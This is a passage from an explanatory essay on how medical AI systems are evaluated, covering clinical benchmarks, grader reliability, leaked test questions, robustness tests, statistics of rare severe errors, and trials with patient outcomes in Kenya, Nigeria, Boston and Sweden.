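They kept four public benchmarks and added one of their own. HealthBench Professional has 525 questions from clinicians, and PhysicianBench has 100 tasks such as finding a test result, deciding on a treatment and entering the order. CHI-Bench covers 75 administrative jobs, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. Of the other two, one has 22 computing tasks from medical research and the other has 312 difficult diagnoses. The table shows the five models with the highest overall scores in November 2026.

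| Model | Overall | Reasoning | PhysicianBench | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 54.2 | 59 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 61 | 22.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 62 | 25.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 58.7 | 46 | 16.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 58.3 | 40 | 14.2 |

GPT-6 Astra is the best of the five models at reasoning but one of the worst at carrying out a task in a patient's record. A hospital that let it place orders because it diagnoses well would be relying on a score that doesn't measure that ability.

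The strict scoring of PhysicianBench also shows how small failure rates add up. Fable 5.1 failed about 9 percent of individual steps, but the average case has almost seven steps, and it failed 38 percent of cases. If the failures had been spread randomly across steps, it would have failed about 48 percent of cases.

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Newer models have probably widened the gap. Among the six specialties that Nie and colleagues name, GPT-6 Astra scored lowest in pediatrics, at 56.5.

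OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own models on it, but its choice of cases did not obviously favour AI. Physicians who were trying to make models fail supplied about a third of the cases, and hard conversations were 3.5 times as common as in the pool they came from. A stronger objection is that the rubrics reward complete written answers, which busy doctors rarely have reason to produce.

On the original HealthBench, doctors in September 2024 could improve the answers of OpenAI's models by editing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that by April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' answers. This is what one would expect if the models were approaching the error rate at which review stops helping, though it doesn't prove that editing would have made the newer answers worse.

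### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. That is a modest standard. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites a study of emergency cases in which physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time.

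A grader can agree with physicians as closely as they agree with each other and still score too generously. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B graded HealthBench answers and agreed with individual physicians slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet it scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's own grader had, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest cases. A five-point lead between two systems therefore means little unless the same grader scored both.

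Scores may also depend on which company made the grading model. OpenAI models graded both of the reasoning benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lead. Their lead may be real, and regrading the answers with another company's model would be a cheap way to check. The risk of biased grading is greater if an LLM also writes the criteria, which is tempting because physicians' time is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that models overrate answers when they apply criteria they wrote themselves.

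### Leaked questions and tidy cases

LLMs learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmark questions and answers are published. A model that has seen a question may have memorized the answer, which makes its score a weaker guide to how it would perform on new patients. Keeping the test file private only partly solves this, because the cases may come from published sources. Nie and colleagues keep 312 diagnoses private, but these are adapted from case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, also use 300 cases from that journal to test AI second opinions. The safest test cases are unpublished or date from after the model's training.

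Benchmark cases are also tidier than real ones. Of the 1,034 tasks that Nie and colleagues use, 1,032 are text-only, and only 79 of the 388 benchmarks they collected involve more than one round of conversation. Sebin and Sebin cite a review of 4,609 studies of clinical LLMs, of which 1,048 used data from real patients. In the other studies, nobody tested whether the AI could handle a scanned letter, a drug list two years out of date, or a note pasted from another patient's file.

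### The urgent care comparison

Using real visits solves the problem of tidiness but can introduce other problems. K Health, a company that offers medical visits by video, compared its AI with the physicians who treated its patients. Before the physician's visit, the AI asked each patient about 25 questions by text, read the medical record and, if it was confident enough, recommended a diagnosis and treatment. Graders judged 86 percent of the AI's recommendations to be optimal or reasonable, compared with 79 percent of the physicians' decisions.

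*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, an appraisal of the study by the physician Shahriar, describes how the researchers narrowed 1,023 visits to the 461 they compared. They kept 733 visits for common complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. They then removed 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, and 45 in which the clinician was not a physician. The AI therefore made no recommendation in 21 percent of these common-complaint visits with complete records, although the complaints were simple.

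If those 133 visits are counted as lacking an acceptable recommendation, the AI's figure falls from 86 to about 67 percent. The 86 percent figure is fair for a clinic that hands every declined visit to a physician. But the physicians in the study had to treat everyone, and nobody graded how they did on the 133 visits, so the study cannot show that the AI is better than a physician at urgent care as a whole.

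The graders also knew which recommendation came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. Blinding matters most when the right answer is debatable, as it often was in this study. The AI and the physician differed in 199 visits, and in 114 of those the first two graders disagreed so much that a third was needed. In the Boston emergency study, the graders did not know which answers came from the AI and could seldom guess.

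Among those 199 visits, graders found an inadequate or potentially harmful recommendation in 111. The worse recommendation was the physician's in 71 of them and the AI's in 40. The physicians may not have read the AI's advice before deciding, and they had spoken to the patient, so these counts alone don't establish that departing from the advice made care worse more often than better.

If physicians do read the AI's advice first, their decisions are no longer an independent standard for judging it. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2 percent of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, and it may partly reflect automation bias.

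### When patients supply the facts

Researchers testing a medical AI usually give it the whole case, while a patient using a chatbot has to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomized study at Oxford with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being at home with the problem, then named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some were assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

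When given the full scenario, the LLMs identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the odds of identifying one were 1.76 times as high among people who were not assigned an LLM. People assigned an LLM were also no better at choosing what action to take.

In the transcripts, the three LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69 percent of cases. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the LLM made a correct suggestion, and by at least 34 more between that suggestion and the participant's final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out information the LLM needed, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The LLMs also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms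 of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Benchmark questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues gave the models MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80 percent while participants succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. When LLMs played the patients instead, they did better than the real people, and their results varied less and matched the real ones only weakly. This is a reason for caution about the many studies that test medical AI on simulated patients, although actors may behave more like real patients than an LLM does.

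The participants were healthy and had no stake in the answer, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but gathering and clarifying information is still a relative weakness. When Nie and colleagues sorted the HealthBench Professional criteria by subject, it was the lowest-scoring subject for seven of the ten best models. A physician who reviews only the transcript, as in the g-AMIE study, also lacks any facts the conversation left out.

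### Changing the question

Robustness tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a single score. The researcher takes a case that a model gets right, changes one thing, and runs it again. The model's answer should stay the same if the change is irrelevant, such as a different order of answer choices, but should change if it is relevant, such as a different X-ray.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer should still choose correctly, while one that relies on a familiar pairing of question and answer would pick another option. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, went from 63 correct answers to 57. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55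 to 29, and the other four models each gave between 11 and 25 fewer correct answers.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely partly on pattern matching. The new questions may also be harder, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative, whereas the original questions only required recognizing the best one. No physicians took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

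*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer series of tests of six models on questions that include a medical image. The results for GPT-5 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* show how one test builds on another.

| Change to the questions | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, all questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image, 175 questions that can't be answered without it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
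| Shuffle the options as well, image still missing | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Swap the wrong options for irrelevant ones, image still missing | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Swap the image so that another option becomes correct, 40 questions | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Guessing among five options gives a score of 20 percent. GPT-5 scored almost twice that without an image it needed, so it was getting clues from something else. In the fourth row, the wrong options were irrelevant, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's score rose to 90.9 percent with the image, but fell to chance without it. GPT-5 had apparently been relying on the familiar set of options, either because it had seen the question in training or because it had learned which diagnosis tends to be correct among those options.

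The last row is the most worrying for a clinic, because the model often kept an answer that the image no longer supported. Still, 51.7 percent is far above chance, so GPT-5 did use the images, and some of the new ones may have been harder to read. GPT-4o got only 3.4 percent of the 175 questions right without their images, mainly because it refused to answer. It would rank last on a leaderboard, although a careful radiologist would also refuse to answer without the image.

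Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models are steadier in some ways but still fragile in others. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max all recognized which cases were urgent even when the surrounding story changed, reversing only about 5 percent of these judgments. However, emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's main index by 39 percent. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgment. All the recent systems in the NOHARM study also gave worse advice when irrelevant details changed. These experiments did not include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so the weaknesses may have shrunk since.

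An even easier test is to run an unchanged case several times, but this can reveal only errors that vary between runs. Suppose one system has a 95 percent chance of being right on each case, while another is always right on 95 cases in 100 and always wrong on the other five, so their average scores are the same. A hospital could run the first system five times and send a physician the cases where the answers differ. The second system would repeat the same mistakes on every run, and only an outside check would find them.

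### New hospitals, patients and versions

A system can also fail in a new hospital because the equipment there is different. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that looked for cancer on 100 slides of thyroid cells. With images from a slide scanner, it gave a cancerous slide a higher score than a benign one 97.8 percent of the time. With smartphone photographs of the same slides, the figure fell to 89.5 percent. Only the camera had changed, so it caused the drop. Training the model on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 96.0 percent.

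Researchers have to keep at least one whole hospital out of the training data to test for this. Li and Wang criticize a study that mixed patients from two hospitals before dividing them into training and test groups. Its model scored 98 percent on the same measure, but it had already been trained on data from both hospitals' equipment, and the test group had only 42 patients. Researchers also have to keep all of a patient's images in the same group, or the model can succeed by recognizing the patient.

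Averages can hide poor results for particular groups of patients. Sebin and Sebin cite an algorithm that used past spending on care as a stand-in for how ill people were, and so underestimated illness among Black patients. This bias would have remained even if the algorithm had predicted spending accurately for everyone. Results can also differ by specialty. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 64.3 in obstetrics and gynecology but 45.4 in psychiatry.

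A new version of a model needs testing again, even if it is meant to be an improvement. Nie and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and its successor GPT-6 Luna, which costs about half as much. Both scored 48.9 in reasoning, but on tasks that require action the older model scored 29.0 and the newer one 24.7. The software around a model can matter more than the version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 46.2, 45.9 and 48.1 on HealthBench Professional, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher inside the product for clinicians. Updates are common in medical devices too. Sebin and Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9 percent of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version.

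### Rare severe errors

Average accuracy depends mostly on common cases and common mistakes. Severe errors may be so rare that a model makes none on a benchmark, and a small test in which an error doesn't appear is weak evidence that it won't occur.

Statistics gives a simple limit. If a system makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

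(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval.

| Cases without a severe error | Highest rate still plausible | Severe errors this would allow per 200,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 525 | 0.57% | 1,143 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

A perfect result on 3,000 cases rules out only severe error rates above 0.1 percent. A system that handles 200,000 prescription renewals a year could still make up to 200 severe errors annually.

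Even this limit is optimistic for most benchmarks. It holds only if the test cases are independent and are a random sample of the cases the system will handle, but benchmark cases are chosen for their difficulty or teaching value. Repeating questions or varying them doesn't add independent cases. Running 525 questions eight times produces 4,200 answers but still only 525 cases, and ten variants of one case can't stand in for ten patients. The grader also has to recognize severe errors. If graders notice only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to about 3.75/*n*.

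The same problem arises for subgroups. If a system makes no errors in a test of 3,000 patients and 5 percent of them are pregnant, the test includes only 150 pregnant patients, so an error rate as high as 2 percent is still plausible for that group.

Comparing an AI's rate of rare errors with that of physicians takes even more cases. Suppose physicians make a severe error in 0.1 percent of cases and an AI in 0.2 percent. A study would need about 23,500 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Physicians' own rate is seldom known this precisely, so requiring proof that AI makes fewer severe errors may hold it to a standard that no physician has met.

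### A minimum set of tests

A developer or hospital that says an AI system matches clinicians at a task should be able to show at least the following:

1. The test used the exact version, settings and surrounding software that patients will encounter.
2. The cases were unpublished, and came one after another from ordinary practice, with their missing and contradictory records left in. At least one hospital had contributed nothing to the system's training.
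3. If patients will type their own symptoms, real people did so in the test.
4. The researchers repeated each case and made changes that should and should not affect the answer. Physicians answered some of the altered cases as well, so that there is a human figure to compare with.
5. Specialists counted severe errors separately from other errors, and the report gives the highest rate still plausible, both overall and for the patients most at risk.

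The comparison with physicians needs the most care. The physicians should be people who do this work every day, and they should have their usual references and a realistic amount of time. They should see the same cases and information as the AI, but not its answers. If they could normally question or examine the patient, the study should also test them with that access, because otherwise it leaves out their main advantage over the AI. Graders should judge both sets of answers in the same format without knowing who wrote them. The study should include cases the AI declines in its totals and report how the physicians did on them.

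Before the study, researchers should decide how much worse than physicians the AI can perform and still count as matching them. A result within that margin is called non-inferior. The margin should be much narrower for severe errors than for overall accuracy, and the severe-error margin determines how many cases the study needs. When the developer changes the model, the hospital should rerun the tests before using the new version in patient care. Monitoring after deployment has to catch errors too rare for the tests to detect.

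## What trials with patient outcomes have found

Sumant Ranji, a physician, objects to the case Emanuel and his co-authors make for autonomous AI because an AI can pass every laboratory test without making patients healthier. Health services traditionally assess quality by structures (such as staff and equipment), processes and outcomes. They hope that improving a process linked to good outcomes will improve the outcomes too, but Ranji writes that over decades of such work it often hasn't. Some process measures are closely linked to outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. He warns that studies of AI, many of which measure only processes, risk repeating the mistake.

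His example is a Kenyan trial of an AI tool that improved clinicians' records without a clear benefit to patients. Researchers studied the tool twice in the same chain of clinics, first mainly by counting errors and then by following patients.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in. A green signal means the tool found no problem, and a yellow signal offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still decides what to do.

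*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had AI Consult, a decision support tool, with visits to clinicians who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians read visit records and marked the errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

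Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study. The reviewers saw only the records, and a tool that reminds a clinician to write down a missing detail will make her record look better even if she already knew the detail and acted on it. The improvements were also larger when LLMs graded the visits than when physicians did. Based on GPT-4.1's grades, treatment errors fell by 22 percent.

The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and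 family physicians who did not know which patients were in the AI group judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for the tool, and two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

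### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw figures slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted figure favours working with it. They probably differ because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients. With only about six officers per clinic, chance could easily give one clinic mostly AI users and another mostly non-users. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

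Some clinics also have sicker patients than others. If AI users worked more often at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it is. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
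| **Both clinics** | **60 of 4,000 (1.5%)** | **80 of 4,000 (2.0%)** |

AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic B, where failures are more common. Adjusting for clinic corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

In the trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation. But they are weaker evidence than separately calculated estimates would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

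The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners sized it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. If AI does lower the odds of failure by 23 percent, a trial of the same design would need about 40,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That chance depends on the number of failures, and this trial had only 196. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

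Even fewer patients died or were admitted to hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial does not rule out a near doubling of the odds with AI. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events.

Ranji's summary, "The process improved, but the outcome did not", is too strong. The trial did not show that outcomes improved, but its best estimate was an improvement. His wider objection still holds, because no one could have predicted from the 13 percent reduction in treatment errors how many patients would recover.

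The patients' conditions may explain part of the gap. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many people in primary care have conditions that get better on their own, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. The tool may also have improved records more than treatment. Reviewers of 2,000 records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group clearly higher. But among patients with a fever who received antibiotics or might have needed them, treatment was correct for 42 percent with AI and 46 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

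### When the AI checks the clinician

In the Kenyan studies, the clinician makes the decision and the AI looks for errors, so the studies cannot show how much safety a physician adds by reviewing an AI. They do show that clinicians may ignore good advice from an AI when they are free to do so.

An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered 72 percent of these decisions unjustified.

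The panel judged 716 decisions unjustified. Officers refused the advice outright in only 232 cases, so refusal can explain fewer than a third of these decisions. In at least 484 of them, the officer had followed the advice at least partly. Only 42 alerts contained unsafe advice, so the usual fault was probably that officers followed part of a sound recommendation and left out the rest. However, the panel worked from records, and an officer may have had a reason she did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

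Automation bias was evidently not the main problem here. Officers may also have learned from the warnings. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool. They may have made fewer mistakes or learned what to write to avoid an alert.

### What the physician in the next room saw

Reviewers who read only the record cannot know what the clinician failed to notice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan, then received an LLM's comments and could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's original and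 revised plans without being told which was which. Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

After using the LLM, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and they said that it helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits. Academic physicians who reviewed the records of 59 patients found that the share of plans with errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined those 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Across all the patients whose plans they rated blind, the examining physicians found an error in 64 percent of original plans and 63 percent of revised ones.

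The laboratory results also showed little benefit. The LLM's advice led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infection, with one positive result in each group. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Patients were no more likely to have a plan that matched their test results.

The academic reviewers may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academic reviewers valued the additional care more highly. Treating blood pressure prevents strokes years later, a benefit that a malaria test would not detect and a physician focused on today's complaint would overlook. But the study shows that whether an AI appears to help can depend on who judges it, even when everyone rates the same plans.

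The study also measured how well health workers separated good advice from bad. The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Health workers followed 37 percent of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34 percent of those that would have moved it further away. They rejected much of the advice, almost regardless of its quality. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations, and a physician's plan is an imperfect standard. The health workers had much less training than a physician, so this is a poor estimate of how well physicians would do.

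The study has no patient outcomes because nobody acted on the health workers' plans. It is better understood as a test of the process measures that other studies rely on.

### AMIE with real patients

Google's medical chatbot AMIE did far better than physicians in consultations with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, and the clinician received the transcript.

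A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. She had to stop the conversation if the patient asked, or if she saw immediate danger to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm. Afterwards she spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. This was closer supervision than routine review because she could step in before the patient acted on a wrong statement.

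No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors spoke up in three. One asked more about the patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's error of treating a past operation as upcoming. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Screening missed two more patients, who had to leave the study during the chat because their real concern was an excluded subject, not the reason on their booking. A clinic that let an AI handle only "simple" bookings would face the same problem.

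Eight weeks later, physicians used medical records to establish a final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had attended their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 90 percent of them and ranked it first for 56 percent. Raters who did not know whether a diagnosis or plan came from AMIE or a clinician found the two about equally good overall, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

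AMIE far outperformed physicians in the simulations, but not in this study. Physicians in the simulations had to consult by text, while those in this study could talk to and examine patients as usual. They could also read the patient's file and AMIE's transcript, so they had more information than AMIE and may have used its work, although in 16 of 60 completed surveys the clinician had not read the transcript. The study, which Alphabet funded, had no group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the conversations changed anyone's health.

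### Mammography with one fewer reader

The best evidence on removing a human check comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make one of those readings unnecessary for most women, and included follow-up to identify cancers that screening had missed.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which the image archive randomly assigned each woman, after her examination, to standard or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored the images from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists knew the score and, when it was 8 or higher, could see the software's marks on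 suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1 percent for further tests unless the software's alarm was obviously false.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grew quickly after the examination, while others were already visible but the readers missed them. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so their number is a much better guide to patients' health than the number of cancers detected.

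*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The table also includes screening detection rates from an earlier analysis and interval cancer totals from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
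|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. Among the first 80,000 women, they did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the group without AI, including those at meetings where two radiologists settled difficult cases.

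The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that standard. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34 and the trial would have failed. The result depended on both the trial's size and AI-supported reading doing somewhat better than standard reading.

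Finding more cancers can also do harm, because some would never have caused symptoms and treating them brings no benefit. Among the first 80,000 women, screening detected 41 more cancers in the AI group, and 22 of these were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lund University says the additional cancers in the whole trial were mostly small invasive ones, which gives more reason to expect a benefit. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated unnecessarily.

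MASAI does not show that a hospital can screen without a radiologist, because a radiologist read every woman's images and the software could not clear or recall anyone by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. They could also recall a woman because she had reported a lump, which the software did not take into account. The trial removed a reader and gave the remaining one AI support at the same time, so its results cannot separate the two effects. The second radiologist may still have been useful, with the AI making up for her absence. All the images were read at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

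Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without a first human reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, compared with two radiologists, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many. These figures make a trial of AI alone reasonable, but they exclude cancers that were missed until later.

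### The trial that would settle the question

None of these studies compares an AI acting alone with the same AI under routine physician review. A trial of prescription renewals could make this comparison. Software would assign each patient to a group at random, much as the image archive did in MASAI, to avoid the differences between clinics in the Kenyan trial. The AI's decisions would take effect immediately in one group, while in the other a physician would first approve or change each decision, with no more time than in ordinary practice. Assessors who did not know which group each patient was in would then count cases of severe harm.

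Autonomous operation could be worthwhile even if it were slightly less safe than physician review, because it saves physicians time and spares patients a wait. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference cannot show that autonomous operation is not much worse, because a small enough trial will miss almost any difference. A non-inferiority trial, like MASAI, requires evidence that the new method is not much worse. Autonomous operation would pass only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of its harm to harm under review were below a margin, *M*, fixed in advance.

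The number of harmful events determines how large the trial must be. If *E* events are split evenly between two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√*E*. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the two methods are equally safe, ln *M* must be at least 2.8 standard errors, so

*E* ≈ (5.6 / ln *M*)²

A margin of 20 percent (*M* = 1.2) therefore requires about 940 events, and a margin of 50 percent about 190. Dividing the number of events by the event rate gives the number of patients.

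| Outcome and its rate | Patients for a 20% margin | Patients for a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2% as in Kenya | 47,000 | 9,500 |
| Death or hospital admission, 0.33% as in Kenya | 285,000 | 58,000 |
| Severe harm, 0.1% (hypothetical) | 940,000 | 190,000 |

These totals assume that the trial randomises individual patients. Randomising clinicians, as in Kenya, could require half as many again.

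The choice of margin is partly a moral one. If a system handles 200,000 renewals a year and severe harm occurs in 0.1 percent of them, a 20 percent margin allows up to 40 additional cases of severe harm a year, and a 50 percent margin allows up to 100. In drug trials, researchers usually set the margin so that a drug that passes must still be better than no treatment. They can't do that here because nobody has measured how much severe harm routine review prevents. A hospital could instead estimate how much harm physicians would prevent if they spent the same hours on other patients, and set the margin below that.

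Margins can also compound across trials. If one trial allows 20 percent more interval cancers after removing the second radiologist, and a later one allows another 20 percent after removing the first, the combined increase could reach 44 percent. The later trial should therefore include a group with the original two readers.

The result will depend partly on how carefully the physicians review. If they approve nearly everything unread, autonomous operation will probably pass. That result would fairly reflect review as these physicians practise it, but careful review might have prevented more harm. The researchers should therefore record how long physicians spend on each case, and have specialists measure the catch rate and false override rate in a sample of cases.

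A more efficient design would randomise only the disagreements. A physician would review every renewal, and when she wanted to change one, either her version or the AI's would be chosen at random to take effect. Suppose physicians want to change 4 percent of renewals, and severe harm follows 2 percent of those renewals when the physician's version takes effect and 3 percent when the AI's does. If the rate among all other renewals is 0.1 percent, an ordinary trial would need to follow about 380,000 patients to detect the difference. A trial that randomised only disagreements would need to follow about 7,600, drawn from roughly 190,000 renewals. But no ethics committee would allow randomisation when the physician believed the AI's version would kill the patient, so the trial would have to exclude the cases in which review may matter most. It would also miss any harm from the delay that review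 causes, since every patient would wait for review.

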